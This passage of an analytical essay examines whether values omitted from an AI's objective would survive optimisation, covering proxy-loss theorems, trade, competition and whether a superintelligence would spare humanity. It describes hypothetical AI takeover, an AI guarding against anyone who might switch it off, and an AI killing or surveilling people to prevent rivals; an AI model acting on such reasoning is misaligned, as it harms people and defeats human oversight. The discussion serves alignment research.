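Neth objects that this theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and the real world's floors might not be. His own model of happiness and beauty satisfies the compactness condition, but people who start with 2 units of each still gain from an AI that maximises happiness alone. Beauty can't fall below zero in the model, so the total ends slightly higher than it began.

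The result in this model depends heavily on the floor for beauty. A floor below zero allows negative beauty, which might represent ugliness that people find painful. If the floor is about −0.26, an AI that starts at (2, 2) leaves the total unchanged, and any lower floor makes people worse off. With a floor of −10, the total ends at about −5.7, and the AI gains only 0.07 more units of happiness than it would with a floor of zero.

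Anyone who uses Theorem 2 to predict a catastrophe has to say which omitted value could fall that low. For many good things, the worst case is absence, since a world can't contain fewer than zero cathedrals. The loss of freedom from suffering is more worrying, because suffering could grow in intensity and extent. But the AI would also need a reason to increase suffering. In the model it always has one, because lowering any attribute frees resources.

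Theorem 2 shows that for any size of loss, there is a floor low enough to produce it. It doesn't show that the floors we have would produce losses of any size. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* draws a similar distinction about the claim that optimising a wrongly specified goal would cause human extinction. That claim might mean that for every such goal some amount of optimisation is dangerous, or, much more strongly, that one particular amount is dangerous for every such goal.

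Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state has a utility below −100, the theorem's set for u = −100 contains every feasible state. Since C places no limit on how far an attribute can fall, that set is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth thinks this restriction is implausible, because optimising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a worst possible world.

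His example squeezes the total x + y between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). The ranking of worlds stays the same, so happiness-only optimisation still takes people from (3, 3) to somewhere worse. But compactness fails, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. For a similar reason, the theorem doesn't cover the product rule in the ten-value example, whose lowest value is zero, even though that is one of the rules under which a single omission does the most damage.

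### Neth's balance conditions

Neth wants a condition that fits proxy failure better, and he proposes two. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, concerns the best feasible worlds:

- In every feasible state that maximises true utility, some omitted feature is above its floor.

Under Theorem 1, every omitted feature ends up at its floor, so if Minimal Balance holds, the AI's final state can't be one of the best. Neth motivates the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. An ideal settlement would presumably give something to at least one party that the AI fails to represent. The condition could fail if all the omitted values required so many resources that even someone who cared about them would choose to forgo them all.

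But falling short of the best is a low bar for harm. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which compares the result with the starting state s₀:

- Some omitted feature k is above its floor in s₀, and u(s₀) > u(s) for every feasible state s in which k is at its floor.

Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the AI eventually makes the world worse than it was. In the two-feature model, Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), because no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds in both cases, since the best feasible world contains some beauty.

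Neth measures the two kinds of loss separately. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible world minus the value of the world that the AI produces, here about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting world minus the value of the AI's world, which is about 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Discovering and maximising the true utility function would be better than optimising happiness alone if doing so used up less value than the ideal proxy loss.

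The argument that the AI makes things worse depends almost entirely on Actual Balance, the condition that any world with k at its floor is worse than the present. Theorem 1 establishes only that k goes to its floor. Whether Actual Balance is believable depends, again, on how values combine. If people now use only 10 of the 100 units in the ten-value world, the condition holds when values are multiplied, because a zero in any of them makes the total zero, which is worse than what people have now. But it fails when the square roots of the values are added, because a world without beauty could then be worth three times the present one.

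Neth supports the condition with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone built it. The present world is at least somewhat balanced, perhaps for reasons that nobody can measure. This is good advice for a department that maximises its number of publications, one of Neth's examples, but it is less convincing for a superintelligence that could use a large part of the observable universe. The more resources the AI brings in, the more plausible it becomes that a lopsided world would be better than the present one, unless some values really do multiply.

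The balance conditions have the advantage of assuming less than compactness does about how value is measured. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only the set of best worlds. But because they assume so little, neither distinguishes a small loss from a ruinous one. In Neth's squeezed version of the model, the fall from (3, 3) still counts as a loss, but it is only about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

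### How much of the best future a flaw can cost

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) try to measure the loss. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, meaning what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5.

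Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. Most people would call this a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still contain a flaw that loses most of the value the future could have had, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

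Several of their examples involve a value that society has left out. Suppose future beings live in constant bliss but have no knowledge, friendship or beauty. This may be close to ideal if only experience matters, but it may have lost almost everything of value if the other goods matter in themselves. Suppose instead that people lead rich lives of friendship and achievement. If only experience matters, they may have wasted resources that could have supported far more bliss. There is often no choice that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. Society might also treat conscious digital beings as property, or fill the future with identical lives when diversity was important.

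Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could greatly reduce the value of the future, because that value may be roughly a product of many independent factors. They compare this to a person who has good relationships, money and physical health but suffers from severe depression. That person is one problem away from an excellent life, but their wellbeing may be closer to average than to excellent.

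The toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results. Its reported figures match a version with five factors. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that 0.48. If you average the same draws instead of multiplying them, about 69 per cent of futures reach half of the new 99.9th-percentile score.

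The model shows what follows if values multiply, but offers no evidence that they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more systematic argument that doesn't depend on multiplication. They divide moral views into "easygoing" ones, on which a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" ones, on which very few are. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, including many that add values together.

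If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a wonderful civilisation that fills the Milky Way and stops there achieves about one 20-billionth of what it could have, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. How those resources are used matters just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to produce far more value per unit than nearly all the others, as the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones. If each unit of resources spent on the tenth value in the ten-value example were worth 1,000, and each unit spent on the others 1, the best world would be worth 100,000, while an AI that omitted the tenth value could make a world worth at most 100. A plain sum therefore limits the damage from an omission only if the omitted value doesn't produce far more value per unit than the rest.

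Other views place an upper limit on how good the future can be, so that a civilisation can get close to the limit without using every galaxy. On these views, how much a small amount of bad matters depends on whether good and bad things go into one total before the limit applies, or have separate limits. Suppose the first unit of good achieves half the maximum, the next a quarter, and so on, with bad things following the same pattern below zero. One future has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and nothing bad. With one total, the first future has nine net units and scores 0.998, against 0.969 for the second. With separate limits, the first scores only 0.499, because the unit of bad subtracts half the maximum. If the limits are separate, a vast civilisation therefore has to eliminate nearly everything bad to be mostly great.

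Adding good and bad into one total makes a mostly great future much easier to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find that approach strange too. If a million galaxies of good cancelled out a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. They conclude that only a small share of plausible views are easygoing. They also admit that fussy views can imply, uncomfortably, that a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful.

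Someone might reasonably treat that result as a reason to doubt the fussy views. Even if you accept them, they support a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He claims that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill compare each future with the best one available. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against confusing the two. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, though a future described that way may sound barren. An AI that filled the world with health and happiness but left no beauty could lose most of the attainable value, and the people living there might still have very good lives.

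## How an omitted value could survive without a term

The losses described so far arise only if the omitted value falls to its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem guarantees the fall, but their model leaves out most of what might prevent it. Outside the model, beauty might be useful to an AI that has no term for it, or keeping it might not require the AI to give up anything it values. The AI might also run out of uses for the land under the cathedral, or the land might belong to somebody else.

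### Useful values

Critics of *Value is Fragile* have often attacked its best-known example, boredom. They argue that any agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, and that boredom evolved because it made animals look. A superintelligence would face the same problem and solve it better, so it should end up with a better form of boredom. They also argue that the mind Yudkowsky imagines, which enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, would have false beliefs, and that these are bad for almost any plan. On this view, boredom, curiosity and a concern for truth need no terms of their own, because they are useful for nearly any goal. Premise 4 would then be false for some of the values Yudkowsky was most worried about.

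Yudkowsky's fuller answer is in his essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He accepts that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but he thinks people now want novelty for its own sake, and want a particular kind. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind in response to evidence, though both are repetitive. But people wouldn't want to play the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky calls what people want a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty", and says it is not the most efficient way to find good methods, so an agent that wanted only good methods would do something else.

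A paperclip maximiser, for example, would put some resources into looking for better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As further thinking yielded less, it would think less and make more paperclips, each in the same way.

This could involve very little exploring. Suppose an AI has a thousand days to make paperclips and begins with no way of making them. Each day of research halves the gap between its daily output and the most that physics allows. Its best plan is to do research for 9 days and use the resulting method for the other 991, because a tenth day of research would lose more production than it gained. If the AI had a million days, it should do research for 19 of them, only about twice as many, whereas a human who enjoys novelty would want a thousand times as much of it in a life a thousand times as long.

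The critics can fairly reply that mathematics has no last problem, and that an AI dealing with rivals or alien civilisations might keep meeting new ones. But the areas where perfect play is already known aren't encouraging. Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with only a few pieces left, and many of those moves make no sense to human players. An agent that only wanted to win would have nothing left to explore in these positions and would look up the answer.

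Some of the essay's first readers doubted that people want novelty as much as Yudkowsky thinks. One pointed out that plenty of people can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. That might make a repetitive future less terrible for them, but it gives the AI no reason to let them keep playing.

More generally, usefulness protects a value only while nothing else does the same job with fewer resources. An AI that builds beautiful hospital wards to speed recovery will stop if it finds a pill that works just as well and takes fewer resources to make. A superintelligence is good at finding such substitutes, so this protection is likely to weaken as the AI improves.

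It also matters who has the useful trait. If the critics are right and the AI stays curious forever, the AI would be the one making the discoveries, and it would have no need of human scientists. People who value discovery usually want to take part in it, or at least want somebody to enjoy it.

### Values that cost nothing

An AI has no reason to remove something that doesn't interfere with its goal. Grace gives an example of two goals that look compatible. If one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, making everything a red cube would satisfy both.

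But she adds that if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds after all. Suppose they have 100 units of energy, and that painting an object red takes 1 unit and cutting it into a cube takes another. With 40 objects, both projects together take 80 units, so everything can be a red cube. With 80 objects, they would take 160 units. If an AI that wants everything red controls the energy, it would paint all 80 objects and leave 20 units, enough to cut a quarter of them into cubes. With 100 objects or more, it would leave no energy for cubes.

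The AI need not dislike cubes in any of these cases. As Grace points out, its need for resources is enough to put it in conflict with anyone whose goals require the same resources, even if the goals are otherwise unrelated. The comfortable case of 40 objects may not last, because a superintelligence that wanted as many red things as possible would find more things to paint.

An omitted value is safer if the AI promotes it as a by-product of what it does anyway than if preserving it merely takes no resources. An AI with no reason to destroy something could still destroy it by accident. For example, an AI indifferent to sunsets might block them out with dust from a building site. But suppose an AI makes objects red, and the cheapest red paint also turns them into cubes. Someone who loves cubes would get everything he wanted, and the AI would leave the cubes alone because removing them would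 take extra effort. Even this by-product would last only until the AI found a slightly cheaper red paint that didn't produce cubes.

It is easy to underestimate the resources needed to preserve a value. The nurse who hums on her rounds needs almost nothing extra to hum, but she does need food, warmth and somewhere to live. If a machine could do her work with fewer resources, an AI with no term for her would have better uses for her food and the land it grows on, and the humming would disappear with her. Preserving a value therefore means supporting everything it depends on, which for nearly all the values people care about includes living people.

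### Goals an AI can finish

With 80 objects to paint, the red-loving AI had 20 units of energy left over. If it wants nothing else, it has no reason to keep them from the cube-lover. Economists call a want satiable if enough of a good can satisfy it completely, and an AI whose whole objective was satiable might leave most of the universe alone. Grace says in a footnote that not every utility function leads an agent to try to control everything, since an agent might be easily satisfied or care only about the near future.

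The trouble is that an agent, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, can always be a bit more certain that it has succeeded. Grace describes a more practical case, a range of devices for keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and one that also intelligently controls the windows is further along. The system at the far end takes every good opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a vast mining empire.

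Building a mining empire for the sake of one room can increase expected utility. Suppose the system's utility is 1 if the room is at 68 degrees tomorrow and 0 if it isn't. Its expected utility is then the probability of success. Say the chance of failure is 1 per cent and each further unit of resources, spent on spare boilers or better forecasts, halves it. After 40 units, the chance of failure is about one in 110 trillion. The next unit still raises expected utility by a tiny amount. If that unit has to come from knocking down the cathedral, the system still gains by taking it, because losing the cathedral doesn't reduce its utility.

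The problem is worse if the system wants the room to stay at 68 degrees. If something goes permanently wrong with a probability of one in a million each year, the room has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Cutting the yearly risk to one in a billion raises that chance to 99.9 per cent. But the chance of lasting a billion years is then about 37 per cent, so a system that cares about the longer period has just as much reason to keep reducing the risk. It would want to guard against earthquakes, failing power stations, anyone who might switch it off, and eventually the ageing of the Sun.

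So a limit on utility isn't enough to leave resources unused, because the AI must also gain nothing from extra certainty or protection. This could happen if acquiring more resources carried its own risk. If demolishing the cathedral would make the townspeople angry enough to sabotage the boilers, and this added risk was larger than the one-in-110-trillion risk that the stone could help remove, the system would leave the building alone. The cathedral's safety would then depend on the townspeople's ability to sabotage the boilers, and a superintelligence might find a way to take that ability from them.

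Short-term goals offer more hope. As Grace says, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend time accumulating resources to invest in better chess-playing. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so she sees only a limited economic incentive to train AIs with very long-term goals. An AI whose goals end this afternoon has no use for a spacecraft that arrives in ten thousand years. But it could still do damage before then. A chess program with ten minutes on its clock would take electricity from the hospital next door if that gave it a better move. A deadline protects distant things much better than nearby ones, because it limits how far the AI's plans can reach.

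Grace's range of thermostats also suggests that an AI might stop because it isn't really a maximiser. She points out that nothing physical can maximise utility perfectly, since the computation is intractable. A robot built from a huge number of reflexes might keep a house tidy without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. She expects some demand for systems like this, because employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This may well be true of many AIs. But then the cathedral survives because premise 2 is false of them, which is no reason to think that a maximiser with a modest goal would behave modestly.

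### Something to trade

Premise 5 is that the AI controls the resources V uses. If power is instead divided among many AIs, people and governments, those who care about V may be able to pay for it.

In the cathedral example, the AI gains 2 units by replacing the building with a clinic, and the townspeople lose beauty that they value at 5. If they can give the AI something that adds more than 2 units to its total, and lose less than 5 by doing so, both sides are better off keeping the cathedral. The AI would then keep it for what the townspeople give in return, even though it still has no term for beauty.

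Many economists would argue that people could still trade with a superintelligence that does everything better, because of comparative advantage. The principle comes from David Ricardo, who imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. England needs 100 hours of work for a unit of cloth and 120 for a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each good, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170, and together they have two units of cloth and two of wine. If England spends the same hours only on cloth and Portugal only on wine, they have 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. There is more of both goods to share, even though England is worse at making both. In the same way, people might specialise in whatever they are least bad at and sell it to AIs.

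Yudkowsky disputes this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare it out of generosity, and then turns to trade. Ricardo's law, Yudkowsky writes, doesn't imply that "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out." It also doesn't imply that Europeans would have done best by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

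The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with these statements but argues that they give the wrong explanation. Ricardo compares trading with being left alone. A country that would lose by trading can refuse, so any trade that does happen has to leave both sides at least as well off as before. Horses didn't own themselves and couldn't refuse, so the theory never applied to them. The essay imagines an evil twin of Ricardo whose England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still put the Portuguese to work where they were most productive, but whether this was good for them would depend on what he wanted. An AI that can take the townspeople's land, or force them to work, has no need to pay for either.

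This correction is fair, and it weakens the argument from trade. Comparative advantage assumes that people already have secure control of themselves and their property, so it can't be the reason they would keep that control. Such control is much of what premise 5 denies.

### When work no longer covers upkeep

Even voluntary trade may not pay enough to live on. Suppose a horse earns its owner 5 pounds a day and eats 3 pounds' worth of feed. If a new tractor can do the same work for 2 pounds, nobody will pay more than that for the horse, which is less than its feed costs. Horses could stay in work at the lower rate only if they could live on less. *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage* attributes the decline of working horses to their earnings falling below the cost of feeding them. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes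 that there are far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

The same thing could happen to a human stone carver. If an AI can do his day's work in a minute, and a minute of the AI's time costs a penny, nobody who cares only about the result will pay him more than a penny a day. He may still have a comparative advantage in carving, and both sides may gain from the trade, but he can't live on a penny a day. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills.

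Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* works out the argument for a whole economy. AGI here means artificial general intelligence that can replace human workers in every task. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ. AGIs count as labour and can build more capital, but not more land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, for example, a millionfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages to about a quarter of what they were.

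A fourfold improvement in technology would cancel that fall, which is why Epoch AI's essay is fairly optimistic about the early years. AGIs would do research as well as other work, so technology might improve faster than wages fell. But it can't improve forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down again.

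In an economy with only human workers, if wages drop below what people need to live, the number of workers eventually shrinks and wages recover. AGIs remove this protection because they can go on working at wages that would starve a human. They could also bid up the price of land by using it for computer hardware, which would make food more expensive. The essay gives a personal guess that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and about two in three within 100. These figures allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

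*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade in a way that horses could not. People would also own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. But the essay acknowledges that this isn't a mathematical deduction, and that having work doesn't guarantee having enough to eat.

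Ownership is probably the better hope. Townspeople who own shares in the AI companies, or the cathedral's land, can protect the building without doing any work that an AI would pay for. People over 80 also do little paid work, and their neighbours don't usually vote to confiscate their savings. Grace observes that the earnings of AI systems may well go to their human owners, in which case the systems would not build up power simply by being good at their jobs. Some optimists add that AIs would have their own reasons to respect property, because an AI that helped to seize human wealth would weaken the laws that protect its own, and might lose that wealth when a newer model came along.

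This argument is strongest when each AI is unsure of its future position and no group of them can safely rewrite the law. If the most powerful AIs could agree to respect one another's property but not ours, they could take our land and keep their own property secure. European colonists often did this, keeping strict property law among themselves while taking land from everyone else.

### Competition among many agents

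A world with many powerful agents is safer for V in one way, since no single AI can decide to eliminate it. But if the agents have to compete, V may disappear even when some of them have a term for it.

Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent life while gradually eliminating everything that people care about. In one of his scenarios, people who exist as software hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until there is an advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. In another, humour, love, games and art no longer give people an advantage. People enjoy these things because they once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would go on helping, and thought the most successful way of life might be endless dull work.

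A value could lose most of its share of the world's wealth without anyone attacking the people who hold it. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a fifth of its gains on beauty and grows by 4 per cent. After 500 years, the first group is about 120 times as rich as the second, whose share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to less than 1 per cent. The second group is still far richer than it was, so beauty may be doing well in absolute terms. It is threatened only if the two groups compete for the same limited land and energy.

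The second group could also reinvest everything for 500 years and build its cathedrals afterwards. Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* discusses this reply as the strategy-stealing assumption, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies. A utilitarian can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, and behave differently only at the end, by making happiness instead of paperclips.

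Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. A utilitarian can't copy this, because it would be burning what it wanted, and even a paperclip maximiser would consider it a waste.

In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, both sides would rather spend less. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about arms races because everyone involved has a reason to coordinate, and better technology may help them do it. A locust has no such reason, because it likes the waste. Carlsmith also lists less exotic disadvantages that good agents may face. They may refuse to lie or steal, or have fragile human bodies to protect. They may also spend time reflecting on whether their plan is a good one, or making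 sure that their successors share their values, while less careful rivals move ahead.

How bad this would be depends partly on whether a small force can defend a galaxy against a large one, which nobody knows. If it can, slower groups could keep what they had already settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of this at perhaps 80 per cent, and so expects completely unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20 per cent. Carlsmith sounds surprised that people are so confident about the tactics of space warfare.

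Carlsmith also asks which good things a world of locusts might keep because they are useful. Locusts have to build spaceships, so they would need to be intelligent and keep learning. They might be conscious, if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself. Beauty is more doubtful. Carlsmith doesn't find missiles very beautiful and thinks factories are only okay, though some people hope that whatever works well is beautiful. Cooperation might survive among equals, but that wouldn't help the weak. He compares the treatment of consciousness under extreme competition to holidays in a very demanding job, where the employer allows just enough to keep people working, or none at all.

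Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, which need not be an AI and might be a democratic world government. It could change the rules so that worthwhile ways of life could compete. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, but he finds the prospect frightening because the power to impose that restraint could also produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. Dividing power protects omitted values from a single AI that has no term for them, but leaves them exposed to competition. A singleton would end that competition, but the survival of those values would then depend on what its objective includes.

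| Route to survival | Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The value is the cheapest way to get something the AI does have a term for | The useful work ends, or the AI finds a cheaper substitute |
| By-product or non-rivalry | The value and everything it depends on take nothing the AI could use | A shared need for energy, land or some other scarce resource |
| Satiation | The AI can meet its objective fully and gains nothing from more resources | Extra certainty, or a longer period to guard |
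| Bargaining power | People who hold the value own something that others will pay for and can't simply take | Conquest, earnings below the cost of living, or rivals that spend nothing on the value |

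## How much protection a small or wrongly weighted term gives

An AI might have a term for beauty but give it much less weight than people do. With a weight of w on beauty, the cathedral is worth 10 + 5w to the AI, against 12 for the clinic, so it keeps the cathedral when w is more than 0.4. An AI that values beauty half as much as people do would spare the cathedral, but one with a weight of 0.3 would demolish it, as would an AI with no term for beauty.

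### Dividing resources between a large term and a small one

Most resources can go to several uses at once, so an AI with two terms has to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose it has R units, spends x on health and y on beauty, and gives health a weight of 0.999 and beauty a weight of 0.001. If returns are linear, so that every unit of resources adds as much as the last, the AI maximises

0.999x + 0.001y, with x + y = R.

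Moving one unit from beauty to health loses 0.001 and gains 0.999. This is true however many units the AI has already given to health, so the AI moves every unit there and leaves none for beauty.

Now suppose returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the resources for a value always adds the same amount. The AI maximises

0.999 ln x + 0.001 ln y, with x + y = R.

A small extra amount of resources adds 0.999/x per unit if it goes to health and 0.001/y if it goes to beauty. At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the AI could gain by moving resources from one to the other. So y/x = 0.001/0.999, which gives y = 0.001R, or 0.1 per cent of all resources for beauty. Beauty's share can't fall to zero, because 0.001/y grows without limit as y approaches zero. If its weight were exactly zero, however, beauty would still get nothing.

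The two values needn't have the same kind of returns. If the AI has a million units of resources, beauty gets very different amounts in different cases:

| Returns on health (weight 0.999) | Returns on beauty (weight 0.001) | Units spent on beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | About 0.001 |
| Square root | Square root | About 1 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1,000 |
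| Logarithmic | Linear | 999,001 |

In the last row, health gets the first 999 units. After that, another unit adds less to health than to beauty, even after weighting, so the rest goes to beauty. The shape of the returns can therefore matter more than the weight.

The size of the universe is more reassuring if the AI's main goal also has logarithmic returns, because the AI then spends more on beauty as its resources grow. If the main goal has linear returns and only beauty is logarithmic, the AI spends about a thousandth of a unit on beauty whether it has a million units or a trillion.

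### The price of Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky mainly replies to people who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures its light. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a hole in the shell.

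The hole would cost the AI very little. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth therefore intercepts a fraction

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77.

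Suppose the AI's main goal is linear in energy, and the Sun's whole output is worth 1 to it. Suppose it also has an all-or-nothing term, worth w if Earth keeps its normal sunlight and nothing if it doesn't. If it takes all the light, its utility is 1. If it leaves the hole, its utility is

1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w.

The AI leaves the hole when the weight w is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight of one billionth would be more than enough, even though the main goal is linear, because the AI gets the whole of w by giving up a small amount of its main goal.

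If w, the weight an AI gives to human survival, is zero, the AI has no reason to leave a hole in its solar collectors for Earth, however little sunlight it would lose. If it had to give up a million times less sunlight, the threshold for w would be a million times lower but still above zero. Yudkowsky makes this point with Bernard Arnault, who could spend $77 on a fancy biscuit "if he wanted to". Whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. An AI that did want people alive would need little of the Sun's energy to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

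### What else sparing people would cost

An AI that kept people alive would have to leave them some sunlight, and it might also have to build more slowly, because building factories and power stations as fast as possible would probably wreck Earth's climate. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that this delay would probably lose the AI more resources than anything else it did to keep people alive. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

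An AI with cosmic ambitions would lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, but the loss would be small. If the resources within reach shrank steadily to nothing over 10 billion years, waiting a month would lose about one part in 120 billion of them. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth.

The AI researcher Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that plants and animals contain energy, which an AI would give up by sparing them. An AI that didn't care about them could burn them as well as taking the Sun's energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there.

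People might also interfere with the AI. They had built one superintelligence and could build another, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to protect all its machinery against a rival. Suppose that leaving people free carried a one-in-a-million chance of a rival that took half the AI's resources. The expected loss would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ of those resources, more than a thousand times the loss from giving up the sunlight, and w would have to be larger than 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the AI to leave people free.

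Paul Christiano thinks a powerful AI would need few resources to guard against people. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce humanity's chance of causing it serious trouble to much less than one in a billion. That seems right for a superintelligence that has already taken control. But its precautions would presumably include watching people closely and stopping them from building certain machines, so people would survive but lose some of their freedom.

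### Whether an AI would care a little

If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for or against them could matter more than the resources. Christiano therefore thinks the important question is whether an AI would care about people at all, and he finds it plausible that it would. This kindness would be a concern for what existing weak agents want, and it need only be strong enough to motivate a trivial effort on their behalf.

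Christiano thinks humans are kind enough to spend well over a millionth of humanity's resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He points out that a trillionth would be only about $100 a year. Humans are just one example, but they are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. He also sees little reason for evolution or training to remove a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy.

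You might object that expecting AIs to be kind to humans is like an art lover expecting AIs to love art. Christiano replies that any species that built an AI would wonder whether the AI would spare them, so people aren't asking the question just because they happen to be kind. He adds that developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are often kind, and train them in settings that reward kindness to humans.

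Christiano also argues that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. Suppose an AI's preferences have 300 independent parts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of including some concern for weak agents. The chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. But if the chance for each part is one in a million, the overall chance is about 0.03 per cent. The parts also may not be independent, since they come from the same training. So this argument helps only if kindness isn't extremely rare to begin with, which Christiano's opponents dispute.

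Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In an exchange with Christiano, he argued that most of the many ways to care about what weak agents want would not leave people alive and well. For example, an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, and only the people who wished most carefully would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

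Soares also argued that people may turn down something cheap because the same money has a better use. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the $5 could instead help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI could treat people in the same way. Suppose it would gain w by leaving existing people their sunlight, but 2w by using that energy to run human-like beings that it prefers. It would leave people the sunlight if it had no better option, but here it would use the energy to run the beings it prefers, and existing people would lose their sunlight.

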